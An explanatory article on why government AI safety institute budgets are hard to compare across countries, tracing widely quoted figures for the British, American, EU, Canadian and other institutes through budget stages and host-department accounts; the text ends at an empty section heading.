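# Why government AI safety institute budgets are hard to compare across countries

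## What the institutes are and how a government budget figure comes about

AI safety institutes are government or government-backed bodies that test and study advanced AI systems, whatever their official names. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News ran in November 2026, reported that the American institute has an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the annual budget of its counterpart in the United Kingdom.

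The comparison is between an allocation and a budget, and those words can refer to different stages of public spending. Few of the institutes publish their own accounts, so the available figures come from speeches, budget papers and the accounts of larger organisations. Whether the one-eighth ratio holds depends on where each number came from, whose accounts carry the money, how many years it covers, what each institute gets for free, and how pounds were converted to dollars.

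### What the institutes do

The institutes' central activity is evaluation, which means running tests on an AI model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for early tests: help for criminals and weapon-makers, harm to society, weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and loss of human control over a system.

Most institutes do other work as well. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) sorts the activities of the British, American and Japanese institutes into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations contributing to all three. The mix varies by institute. The paper lists research among the main activities of the UK institute, and developing standards among those of the other two.

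Except for the European Union's AI Office, these institutes do not regulate. The UK government wrote that its institute would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for decisions to release one. The AI Office both tests models and enforces the law. It has legal powers under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and it can demand information from companies and impose sanctions, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. A budget for the AI Office therefore pays for enforcement, which the UK institute does not do.

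### Names and founding dates

The first two institutes appeared a day apart. The US Commerce Department announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (USAISI)*. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the British institute on 2 November, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

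The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the institute in November. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that two of the Taskforce's functions would remain with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT): finding new uses for AI in public services and building up the country's AI capabilities. A sum that ministers announced for the Taskforce may therefore include money for work the institute never took on.

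Both bodies have since changed their names, and a reader who searches budget papers under one name will miss the others.

| Country or region | Names and dates | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute (2 November 2023); AI Security Institute (from 14 February 2025) | DSIT |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute (announced 1 November 2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (from June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (from autumn 2026) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
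| European Union | AI Office (early 2024) | European Commission |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute (February 2024) | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre (named as the country's AI safety institute in May 2024) | Nanyang Technological University |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA (31 January 2025) | Four existing public bodies |

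The British change was almost entirely a change of name. The AI Safety Institute's entry in the government's online register of public bodies closes on 14 February 2025, with the reason "changed name" and the AI Security Institute listed as its successor. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work would not change, although he also gave it a new team on criminal misuse. Budget figures from before and after that date can be treated as one series without much trouble.

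In the United States the institute's duties changed along with its name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a body that stayed inside NIST and kept testing models, but would now also argue abroad against foreign regulation of American technology. The third name followed an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of an era of "super intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the new name by 12 October, but in late November the centre's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed a recent assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI.

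Comparing French entries across years requires similar care. Araujo and colleagues wrote before INESIA existed and listed an AI Evaluation Center for France, so a French row from 2024 and one from 2026 may describe different bodies.

### Where an institute sits

An institute's spending is recorded in the accounts of its host body, the department, agency or university that contains it. Governments have used three hosting arrangements.

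The UK institute is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its costs are part of DSIT's and appear separately only where DSIT chooses to list them.

The US centre is a unit inside a standards agency, which puts one more layer between the legislature and the people doing the tests. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) assigned the task to NIST, which is part of the department, and said the institute would draw on NIST's existing expertise. Some of the people who help the centre may therefore appear in the accounts as ordinary NIST staff. Singapore's institute also belongs to a research organisation, but its host is a university, and the centre existed before the government gave it the new role.

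France's institute, INESIA, is a network of four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, a centre of expertise on digital regulation (PEReN) and the national metrology laboratory (LNE). According to Campus France, the state's agency for promoting French higher education, the government set it up without creating a new legal structure. INESIA therefore has no legal existence apart from its members and no accounts of its own. Estimating its budget means adding up parts of four budgets and deciding which spending belongs to INESIA. LNE had been testing AI systems for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations by the time INESIA opened (LNE, 2025). Counting that work as INESIA's would make the French effort look large, while counting only new money could bring the figure close to zero.

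### One sum of money, stage by stage

The figure given for public funding changes between the speech that announces it and the accounts that record it. The following example uses an invented country, with all amounts in millions of its currency.

A minister at an international summit might promise 100 for an AI safety institute over five years. This announcement gives a multi-year total, a single sum meant to last several years, and no money has moved yet. An announcement can also carry conditions. In 2023, the UK government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much.

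For the institute's second year, the government asks its legislature to approve 24, which is above the yearly average of 20 because the institute plans to buy computers early. This sum is called the budget request, and the legislature may never grant it.

Some legislators want the institute to grow, so they pass a law that allows the government to spend up to 30 on it. In US law, this step is called an authorisation. It permits funding for a programme up to a stated level but doesn't itself provide any money. Many countries have no separate authorisation step. Authorisations produce some of the most misleading figures, because a new law with a number in it reads like a grant of funds.

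The legislature provides the money through an appropriation, its grant for a given year. After a round of cuts, the appropriation is 18. The host body keeps 2 for the lawyers, offices and payroll staff that the institute shares with other units. It plans to give the institute the remaining 16, which is called the allocation.

By the end of the year, the institute has spent 13. Several posts stood empty for months, and a computing contract slipped into the following year. The 13 is the outturn, the amount a body's accounts show it actually spent in a year.

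Now suppose that a neighbouring country's institute had an outturn of 26 in the same year. The neighbour spent twice as much. A comparison that takes the first institute's figure from an earlier stage gives another answer:

| Figure used for the first institute | Amount | Neighbour's 26 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, misread as one year's money | 100 | 0.3 |
| Announcement, divided by five years | 20 | 1.3 |
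| Budget request | 24 | 1.1 |
| Authorisation | 30 | 0.9 |
| Appropriation | 18 | 1.4 |
| Allocation | 16 | 1.6 |
| Outturn | 13 | 2.0 |

Two of the seven rows put the wrong institute in front, and every amount in the table is a correct figure for something.

The outturn is the best of these measures of how much work an institute could pay for. It is also the last to be published, often well after the year has closed, so anyone comparing institutes in the current year has to use figures from an earlier stage. This does little harm if both figures come from the same stage and the writer names it. The comparison becomes misleading when it sets one country's outturn against another's announcement and calls both a "budget".

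The stages can also be far enough apart that an institute exists before it is funded. The US announced its institute in November 2023, and the $10 million to start it came later, in the appropriations for fiscal year 2024, according to *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* by the Insights Association, a market research trade body.

### Staff and free resources

Staff can be counted by headcount, which is the number of people who work for a body whatever their hours, or in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which measure working time, so that two half-time people make one FTE. A secondee is a person lent by another employer, which may or may not keep paying their salary. The full cost per post is one employee's salary plus the cost of their pension, office, equipment and administration.

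An institute that lists 40 people might have 33 full-time equivalents and pay only 28 salaries. Dividing its budget by 40 would make its cost per staff member look too low.

Changes in reporting lines add to the difficulty. In October 2026 Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from the US centre to the White House. Whether such officials still count as the centre's staff depends on who pays them and when the count is made. The centre is so small that three people noticeably change the total.

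In-kind support means goods or services that an organisation receives without paying for them, such as supercomputer time or access to a model. When the UK institute launched, the government gave it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of public supercomputers. Leading AI companies had already pledged early access to their models, and companies and civil society groups had offered to lend it staff. Little of this support needs to appear in the institute's own budget, so an institute elsewhere that rents its computers at market prices will show a larger budget for the same work.

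### Who uses the comparisons

Journalists compare institute budgets across countries to give a sense of scale, as the Associated Press did. Most readers find a fraction of another country's spending easier to grasp than a sum like ten million dollars.

Legislators use budget comparisons to judge whether their own institute has enough money for its tasks. People who want to change an institute's funding use them too. ABC News reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. OpenAI has its own interest in the centre's funding, since it had agreed to work with the centre on safety tests of its models.

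Governments also compare their own funding with that of other countries. In November 2023 the UK government said that its initial £100 million for the Taskforce was more than any other country was providing for AI safety. The £100 million was an announced sum, and most other countries had not yet announced any funding.

The tables that researchers compile, and that others quote, often mix these stages. In the overview that Araujo and colleagues published in October 2024, the "Funding" column lists a total running to 2030 for the United Kingdom, money for a single budget year for the United States, set-up money for the European Union and Singapore, and a sum with no stated period for Canada. The entries for Japan and France are "unclear". Araujo and colleagues made clear what each figure was, but ranking the entries by size would mean very little.

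Other people want to know whether governments have kept promises made at summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced an international network for AI safety. Joining did not commit members to a particular budget. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* left five members, including Germany and South Korea, out of its comparison because they had not announced enough detail about their plans. A country missing from such a table may be spending nothing, or it may be funding the work through bodies not yet labelled institutes. A second announcement of the same money is not evidence that a government has kept its pledge. The figure to look for is an appropriation or, better, an outturn.

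## Tracing the widely quoted figures to their sources

The table of institutes that Araujo and colleagues published in October 2024 lists the United Kingdom's funding as "£100 million until 2030". To find out what that figure means, a reader has to trace it to a primary document from the ministry, legislature or host body that decides the funding.

A reader can trace a quoted figure by following its note to the source it names, finding the number there, and repeating the process with that source's own notes until they reach the primary document. It helps to copy the words around the number at each step, because people who reuse a figure often leave them out. In the primary document, the sentences before and after the number are also worth reading.

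The British entry can be traced back through three earlier documents. A footnote cites the Centre for Future Generations' explainer of 10 September 2024, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, as the source for every row of the table except the Canadian one. The British entry there has a comma that Araujo and colleagues left out: "100 million GBP, funding secured until 2030". The explainer's section on funding gives more detail, listing an initial investment of more than £100 million and a separate commitment to maintain the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030. That account closely follows the UK government's founding paper for the institute, from November 2023. The founding paper describes the £100 million as an investment in the earlier Taskforce, first announced in an April 2023 press release.

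### The British £100 million

In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers called the sum "initial start-up funding" and gave no period for spending it. They planned to spend it on infrastructure for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety was among the aims, but much of the release is about productivity, competitiveness and adoption. The £100 million was therefore meant to fund more than a testing institute.

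The founding paper of November 2023 added a conditional promise of yearly funding, which compilers have read in two incompatible ways. One sentence highlights the initial £100 million. In the next, the government promises to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade". The passage does not give the 2024–25 amount, and the nearest figure a reader could take for it is the £100 million in the previous sentence.

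One reading combines the £100 million with the end of the decade to get "£100 million until 2030", a single sum for the whole period. The other is based on the words "annual amount" and depends on the Taskforce's funding for 2024–25. If the £100 million was meant to cover both 2023–24 and 2024–25, about half of it was for the second year, and the government was promising roughly £50 million a year.

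Other evidence supports the higher figure. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the British budget at about £50 million ($65 million) a year. They attributed this to "CSIS sources", without naming a document or a person.

The two readings give very different amounts. The period from April 2023 to March 2030 covers seven British financial years, which run from April to March. Spread over those years, £100 million is about £14 million a year, while £50 million a year comes to £350 million in total.

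The promise was for an annual amount, so the lower reading, which treats it as one sum for the decade, cannot be right. The £50 million is the better figure, although it depends on an assumption about how the Taskforce divided its money and on people whom CSIS did not identify. It is also still only a promise, made by the Sunak government, which lost office at the election of 4 July 2024, two months before the Centre for Future Generations described the funding as "secured".

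The shorter version that Araujo and colleagues give already appears in the explainer. The key findings at the top of the page put the United Kingdom first, with £100 million "secured until 2030", and a later passage on disparities simply compares the UK's £100 million with an initial $10 million for the United States. The correct account is between those two passages, under a heading that someone looking for a quick number may never reach.

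Other compilers simplified the sum in a similar way. *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, published in June 2024 by the central banking think tank OMFIF, describes the £100 million in its text as an initial investment with ongoing funding to follow. Its table lists only "£100m ($127m)", next to $10 million for the United States and C$50 million for Canada, and gives no time period for any of them.

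### The $10 million average

CSIS also wrote that the annual budgets of the institutes in the international network "currently hover around $10 million", with some notable exceptions. That figure can describe only a handful of the network's ten members. By CSIS's own account, Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute, and several others were still hiring. The exceptions it names are the United Kingdom, a pending American budget request and Canada.

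Some of the annual budgets appear to be multi-year totals divided by the number of years. The European AI Office's initial budget of €46.5 million, for example, is €9.3 million a year over five years. CSIS treated Canada's C$50 million as a special case because the period was "unspecified", but the Centre for Future Generations had reported a month earlier that the money was for five years, in the 2024–2029 federal budget. That is C$10 million a year, or a little over US$7 million, which would have made Canada fairly typical of the group.

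Japan is harder to place because OMFIF and the Centre for Future Generations both looked for a Japanese budget in 2024 and found no public figure. CSIS had spoken privately with officials from several institutes, so it may have known more than was published. Figures from officials can be better than published ones, especially for a new body, but nobody else can trace them to their source. A later writer who repeats "around $10 million" cannot tell which institutes it describes or whether each official was giving an annual budget or a plan.

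CSIS accurately described the American request as an increase of $47.7 million for the institute and for wider work on AI research, standards and testing. It then wrote that approval would greatly raise the network's average budget. However, only money that went to the institute would raise that average, and the request did not reserve all of it for the institute.

### Does the United States spend far less than its peers?

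In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that urged Congress to require safe AI, published *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety*. The piece built on Representative Haley Stevens's argument in a House committee that the United States was underfunding its institute. The Center wrote that the United States had announced less funding than the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Singapore, "with a maximum of $10 million authorized for FY24/25".

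Its first note explains the comparison. The Center took the total funding announced so far from the Centre for Future Generations, which then went by the name International Center for Future Generations, and converted it to dollars. The totals in the explainer are sums of several kinds:

| Institute | Sum in the explainer | What the money was |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million | Start-up money for a taskforce with wider aims, plus a promise of yearly funding |
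| European Union | €46.5 million | Initial budget, moved over from existing budgets, for an office that also enforces the law |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years of funding |
| Singapore | S$50 million (US$37 million) | Set-up grant from 2022 |
| United States | $10 million | A ceiling for one year |

So the headline comparison does set other countries' multi-year totals against one American year. Singapore's government also made its grant two years before it named the Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute, and the explainer could not establish how much of the money was left by 2024. The explainer has a section headed "The EU AI Office is not an AI Safety Institute", yet the office's €46.5 million was used in the American argument as a peer's spending on AI safety.

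The $10 million was a limit on how much existing money NIST could redirect to the institute. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides from a NIST official, showed that the agency could move "up to" $10 million out of a research budget of $857 million, which Congress had just cut from $890 million. OMFIF had called the same amount a "total funding package".

The label "FY24/25" can also mislead. Britain normally writes a single financial year as 2024/25, but American fiscal years take a single number, so an American reader may think the label covers two years and conclude that the institute had $5 million for each. Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy group, published a letter to the House of Representatives in which a coalition of organisations described the limit as up to $10 million "annually", so the figure covers a single year.

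The Center for AI Policy knew that the figures covered different periods. It concedes in the article that American funding is "middling at best" once the figures are annualised, and a second note gives its sources for the length of each commitment. It found no length for the European Union's commitment and assumed five years. The concession is right. Divided over five years, the American ceiling is slightly above Canada's yearly sum and close to the European one, and only the United Kingdom is clearly ahead. The article's title nevertheless keeps the stronger claim, "far less than peers".

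A second argument in the article still holds after the correction. The Center used Stanford University's AI Index to compare institute funding with private investment in AI, and pointed out that the United States invests far more in AI than any other country with an institute. An American institute with an average budget therefore has a much larger industry to keep up with. That is a reasonable case for a bigger budget, though the cost of testing a model does not rise in proportion to investment in the company that built it.

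### How one American request became four numbers

In March 2024 the Biden administration asked Congress for more money for NIST's work on AI. Publications have since reported that request, or the institute's share of it, as $47.7 million, $50 million, $82.7 million and $12.7 million.

The primary document is NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024). One table shows a base of $35 million for AI research, standards and testing and a requested increase of $47.7 million, for a total of $82.7 million. These figures cover NIST's whole AI programme, of which the institute was one part.

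The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), published a day after the White House released the budget, welcomed a proposed "$50 million for the US AI Safety Institute". This figure is probably the $47.7 million increase, rounded up, without the rest of the programme's funding. The coalition letter of 2025 described the same request more carefully. Its signatories asked Congress for the $47.7 million as additional money for one of NIST's accounts, to advance AI research, standards and testing, and listed the institute's $10 million separately.

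Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*, an article on an online reference site, mislabels the $82.7 million, as can happen after several rounds of copying and editing. The summary in the version last edited in January 2026 gives the figure as the institute's own request for 2025. The amount matches NIST's submission, but there it is the request for a whole programme, not for the institute alone.

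The budget table in the body of the article instead lists the request as $12.7 million and describes this as a 727% increase. From a base of $10 million, that would be an increase of only 27%. An increase of 727% gives $82.7 million, so whoever calculated the percentage used the original figure. The next row lists an "additional" $17.7 million for AI standards and testing, which is evidently the $47.7 million. In both cases a 1 has replaced the first digit, and an editing or conversion error seems more likely than a second source. The two rows also present the increase as an addition to the request, which already included it. The $12.7 million row links to NIST's budget submission, which gives the figure as $82.7 million.

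The article's comparison with Britain contains another error. It puts the UK institute's funding at £100 million ($127 million) over two years and calls this about 12 times the American amount "on a per-year basis". Half of $127 million is $63.5 million, or about six times the American $10 million. The 12 comes from dividing two years of British funding by one year of American funding. The Center for AI Policy's headline has the same mismatch, but the article also describes its figure as per-year.

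### What the compilers had to work with

The 2024 comparisons relied on government announcements, which is defensible given how new the institutes were. When the explainer appeared in September 2024, the British and American institutes were both less than a year old, and neither had completed a full financial year, so no full-year figures for actual spending existed. Alex Petropoulos, who wrote the explainer for the Centre for Future Generations, also interviewed institute staff and outside researchers.

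The governments did little to help people compiling the figures. The founding paper for Britain's institute gives no annual funding figure, only the £100 million that ministers were already using to rank Britain first.

Most of the compilers also disclosed the gaps. Petropoulos entered "Unclear" for Japan and France and wrote that the scale of the AI Office's continued funding was unknown. CSIS noted that Canada's figure had no stated period. The Center for AI Policy labelled its figures as announced totals, said it had guessed the period for the European one, and warned that its comparisons were not "apples to apples". Araujo and colleagues named the explainer as their source, which makes their table traceable.

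These disclosures help readers who open the original page, but they do much less for someone who later sees the number in a speech or summary, where the note is usually missing. The shortage of accounts also doesn't excuse every error. Petropoulos had the correct British wording in the same document as the misleading wording, and Longterm Wiki could have avoided its percentage error by checking the arithmetic.

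### Signs of a copied figure

Readers who don't have time to trace a figure can still look for signs that someone copied it without checking, though these signs don't prove that the figure is wrong.

- The qualifying words have gone. Primary documents on institute funding are full of "initial", "up to" and "subject to". A bare "£100 million" or "$10 million" has probably passed through at least one table.
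- The source line names only the compiler. OMFIF's table credits "OMFIF analysis", which gives a reader nothing to open.
- Several publications agree exactly, and their notes lead to the same page. The Center for AI Policy and Araujo and colleagues both took their British figure from the Centre for Future Generations, so the three of them amount to one piece of evidence.
- The currency changes within a document. OMFIF's text gives the Canadian institute "$50m", while its table has C$50 million, or $36 million. Quoting the text as American dollars would overstate the sum by almost 40%.
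- An old conversion is still in use. OMFIF turned £100 million into $127 million in June 2024, and the same $127 million was in Longterm Wiki's article a year and a half later.
- Nearby numbers do not fit. Percentages and ratios are worth recalculating, since an editor who changes a figure often forgets the ones derived from it.
- The figure is older than the claim. A comparison written in 2026 that still gives Britain's funding as £100 million is using a sum that ministers announced in April 2023, before the institute existed.

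## Finding an institute's money inside its host body's budget

DSIT, which hosted the UK institute until July 2026, listed the institute separately in the research budgets it published in 2025, at £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for 2026–27. These are now better figures for the institute than the £100 million that ministers announced in 2023.

A line in a host body's budget is better evidence than a ministerial announcement, but it can be hard to tell which spending belongs to the institute. A company's accounts cover everything it pays for because the law defines where the company ends, but nobody has to define where a directorate of a ministry ends. If an institute has no accounts of its own, its budget depends on which spending someone decides to include, and two careful people can decide differently.

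### What to count

Suppose that an institute inside a large ministry costs the public 60 million a year in all:

| Cost | Millions | Why a compiler might leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of the people who test models | 24 | The ministry reports the pay of all its staff together |
| Computing that the institute rents | 12 | The ministry may buy it through a central contract |
| Grants to outside researchers | 6 | Other organisations do the work |
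| Offices, lawyers, recruitment and payroll | 5 | The ministry provides them to all its units |
| Policy staff who work on AI safety | 3 | They belong to a different team |
| Supercomputer time from another public body | 10 | The institute pays nothing for it |

Counting only rented computing and grants, the two items that look most like project spending, gives a total of 18. The total rises to 42 with the testers' pay, to 50 with offices and policy staff, and to 60 with the supercomputer. The highest total is more than three times the lowest, although the institute does the same work in every case.

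Leaving out pay distorts comparisons the most, and it affects some institutes more than others. An institute that runs its own tests spends far more on salaries than one that commissions tests from contractors, so a comparison without pay makes the first look small beside the second.

Shared services cost less, but they affect the comparison when one institute stands alone and pays for its own lawyers and rent. Leaving them out of the hosted institute's total makes it look cheaper to run than it is.

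Whether to count grants depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. The UK institute leads a £5 million Challenge Fund that awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Including that money shows how much the government spends on the field through the institute, while leaving it out gives a better idea of how much work the institute's own staff can do.

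AI safety policy work is hard to separate from other policy work, because the same civil servants may advise ministers on AI safety one week and on data centres the next. Events are also hard to classify. The AI Safety Summit of November 2023 cost DSIT £27.7 million in 2023–24, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. Adding that to the £50 million a year that CSIS estimated for the institute would raise the British total for that year by more than half.

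### The institute's line in DSIT's research budget

The UK institute was a directorate of DSIT. DSIT's *Accounting officer system statement 2026* (2026), which explains who answers to Parliament for the department's money, lists the public bodies that DSIT oversaw, and the institute is not among them. Two of the listed bodies, the Met Office and the Intellectual Property Office, produce separate accounts because they earn most of their income. Authority to spend passed from DSIT's top official to directors general and then to directors, and the institute's spending went into the department's accounts with everything else.

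DSIT published the £66 million figure on 4 April 2025 in *DSIT research and development (R&D) allocations for 2025/2026* (2025). On 30 October, *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025) repeated the figure and listed £60 million for each of the following four years, which adds up to the often-quoted £240 million. Both documents describe their figures as planned budgets, rounded to the nearest million, so in terms of budget stages they are allocations.

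In the October document, DSIT asked readers to treat the figures as a guide because it intended to move research money between years and away from programmes that were underspending. It said the figures would "not necessarily reconcile to outturn data" at the end of each year.

A footnote to the institute's line describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations". Yet the amount falls by 9% between 2025–26 and 2026–27, and a flat £60 million will buy less each year as prices rise. DSIT did not explain how the smaller sum would maintain the same operations. The first year may have included one-off purchases, or the institute may have expected to find savings. The institute may also have been spending less than £66 million, in which case the figure for 2025–26 overstates its size. Only an outturn could show which explanation is right.

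### The search for actual spending

Parliament approves a department's money through documents called Estimates, which divide it into broad lines. The accounts then report how much was actually spent under each line. The institute has no line of its own. DSIT's *Main Estimate memorandum 2026 to 2027* (2026) places AI in a line called "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", alongside broadband and the Digital Economy Unit.

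Each line is split into resource spending, which pays for day-to-day running, and capital spending, which pays for investment. The British government counts research as capital spending, even when it produces no building or machine.

DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts actual spending on the digital line at £122.1 million of capital and £76.2 million of resource spending. If all the institute's money passed through this line, the institute spent at most about £198 million. That limit is three times its allocation, which is too high to be useful.

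The accounts show why a reader should not assume the institute spent its allocation. Parliament approved £232.4 million of capital for the digital line, but DSIT moved £110.3 million of this, almost half, to other lines, which a department can do without a new vote. The table that records the transfer does not break it down by programme, so a unit within the line could have lost part of its planned money without any public notice.

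In its commentary on capital spending, DSIT attributes £21.3 million of the underspend to its AI Group and blames a supercomputer project. DSIT would probably have mentioned a large underspend at the institute too, so its silence is mild evidence that there wasn't one. But the commentary covers only the main differences, so it could easily have left out a shortfall of a few million pounds.

A second table in the accounts groups spending by main area, but the institute does not appear there either. The nearest entry is "Digital, Broadcasting, Media and Broadband", at £243.3 million. This is £45 million more than the digital line because it also includes spending by separate public bodies in the same field. DSIT's own staff defined "digital" differently in the two tables.

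The written part of the annual report gives more detail about the institute, which had grown to over 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 advanced models. The funding mentioned alongside these achievements is the £240 million planned for the four years from April 2026. Because this sum appears in a set of accounts, a reader could easily mistake it for money already spent.

DSIT's published tables therefore do not establish what the institute spent in 2025–26. The best figure is still the £66 million, which is an allocation. A freedom of information request might produce an actual spending figure, since the department gave a cost for the summit when someone asked.

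### Whether the line includes pay

The other large uncertainty about the £66 million is whether it covers salaries. The figure comes from a table of research budgets, and DSIT budgets for research as capital. DSIT's Estimate memorandum gives staff costs as an example of resource spending. Taken literally, those rules would mean that the institute's salaries are additional to the £66 million.

DSIT's core department and agencies spent £328 million on permanent staff in 2025–26, or about £84,000 per full-time equivalent employee, including pensions. At that rate, 100 technical staff would cost £8.4 million, adding 13% to the institute's total. The true cost is probably higher, because the institute also employs non-technical staff and must compete with AI companies for researchers.

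The literal reading is probably wrong, however. DSIT counted the pay of the UK Space Agency's corporate staff as capital until the agency joined the core department in April 2026, according to DSIT's memorandum. If the pay of a space agency's administrators could count as capital, so could the pay of an AI institute's researchers. The footnote about maintaining current operations also fits better with a line that includes pay, because the institute's operations consist largely of people running tests.

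In the October table, DSIT marked the line for the Office for Life Sciences, another government unit, as "R&D spend only" and explained that it left out funding for manufacturing. The institute's line has no such note. This could mean either that the line covers everything the institute spends or that the institute had no big programme outside research that needed one.

The evidence in these documents is inconclusive, but the £66 million most likely includes the researchers' pay and excludes most of the cost of running the wider department.

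Those shared costs mainly fall in an Estimate line called "Capability", which covers corporate and running costs. Elsewhere in government, Integrated Corporate Services supplied shared services to DSIT, and the Government Property Agency managed its offices. A crude estimate of the institute's share divides the £253 million of resource spending on Capability by the 3,831 people in the core department, which gives £66,000 a head, or £6.6 million for 100 staff. This is too high if the Capability line also covers the pay of policy teams, and the published description is too brief to rule that out.

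Public supercomputers are almost certainly outside the institute's line, but DSIT's documents are inconsistent about where they belong. In DSIT's April 2025 allocations, the AI Research Resource is part of the £8,811 million budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, although DSIT managed the programme itself. The October table has the same £8,811 million, with a note that it leaves out a few unnamed programmes managed by DSIT. By May 2026, the Estimate memorandum attributed the spending to the Digital Economy Unit, in the same broad line as AI.

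For 2026–27, DSIT switched £21.5 million for cloud computing from capital to resource spending. If it did the same with the institute's own cloud contracts, the institute's research line would fall even if it kept renting the same machines.

### A new host department

DSIT published its 2025–26 accounts on 14 July 2026. Eight days later, the government announced that it was breaking up the department. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). DSIT existed until 2026, according to the government's web page for the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, which now lists three departments that took over its work.

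Ministers were slow to give details. On 6 August Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, was still seeking answers about DSIT's breakup. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) quoted her as saying that the distribution of the department's teams "remains unconfirmed". Computer Weekly reported that a minister has since described the institute as part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines the prime minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office.

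The same minister said that UKRI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, would go to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. British spending on AI is now divided between departments. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Onwurah to the minister for AI in September, is addressed to him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

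The move breaks any series of annual figures for the institute. For the first part of 2026–27, the institute belonged to a department whose Estimate for the whole year had already been drawn up, and for the rest of the year it belonged to another. Adding the figures for the two parts together could count some of the money twice.

The risk comes from how British departments account for such transfers. When the Cabinet Office handed its Cyber Directorate to DSIT in June 2025, DSIT reported the year as if the directorate had always belonged to it. If the Cabinet Office does the same with the institute, its accounts for 2026–27 will include all 12 months of the institute's spending, including the months before the move. Adding any institute spending from DSIT would then count it twice.

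Figures for earlier years may not match either. After the cyber transfer, DSIT revised its 2024–25 budget figures to include the new directorate, but it did not revise that year's financial statements because the amounts were too small to matter to the department as a whole. The institute is also small by that standard, so one set of past figures could include it while another does not.

What the figure covers can also change. When the Cabinet Office took over the institute, it also took over AI strategy and public-sector adoption, so a future line labelled "AI" could combine all three. Growth in that line would look like growth in safety testing. The Cabinet Office may also charge its units for offices and lawyers differently from DSIT.

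Restated figures can differ widely even when the host stays the same. DSIT's accounts give its day-to-day spending within Treasury limits in 2024–25 as £545.0 million in one table and £875.3 million in another, both described as restated. The overall totals agree because the first table puts the other £330 million under a different budget heading. A chart of the institute's budget across 2026 should mark the change of host and show which host's figures are on each side.

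### Boundaries in France, Japan and the European Union

Britain's institute is one unit inside one department, whereas the French money is spread across INESIA's four members, which are funded differently. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI is funded from the state budget, while part of the metrology laboratory LNE's income comes from selling testing and certification to companies. An estimate for INESIA would require each member to report what it spent on the network's joint programme, using the same rule for staff who divide their time between that programme and other work. Adding up the members' whole budgets would mostly measure spending on French cybersecurity and computer science.

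Some overviews place Japan's institute under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, a policy body in the Cabinet Office. The institute's office is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that also works on cybersecurity and runs national examinations for IT engineers. IPA has its own accounts, but they cover all of the agency's work. Other ministries and research institutes also contribute to the institute's projects from their own budgets, so a figure for the IPA unit would leave out part of the cost. This may help explain why compilers in 2024 found no public budget for Japan.

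The European AI Office is easy to find in the European Commission's structure, but its testing is hard to separate from its enforcement work. When the Commission described the office's structure in May 2024, one of its five units was called "AI Safety" and another dealt with regulation and compliance. But an official who tests a model to see whether its developer has complied with the AI Act is both evaluating the model and enforcing the law, so any split of that official's salary between the two is a convention. Someone comparing budgets could fairly count the whole office and say so, or count only the safety unit and warn that some testing happens elsewhere.

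### Asking the funder or the institute

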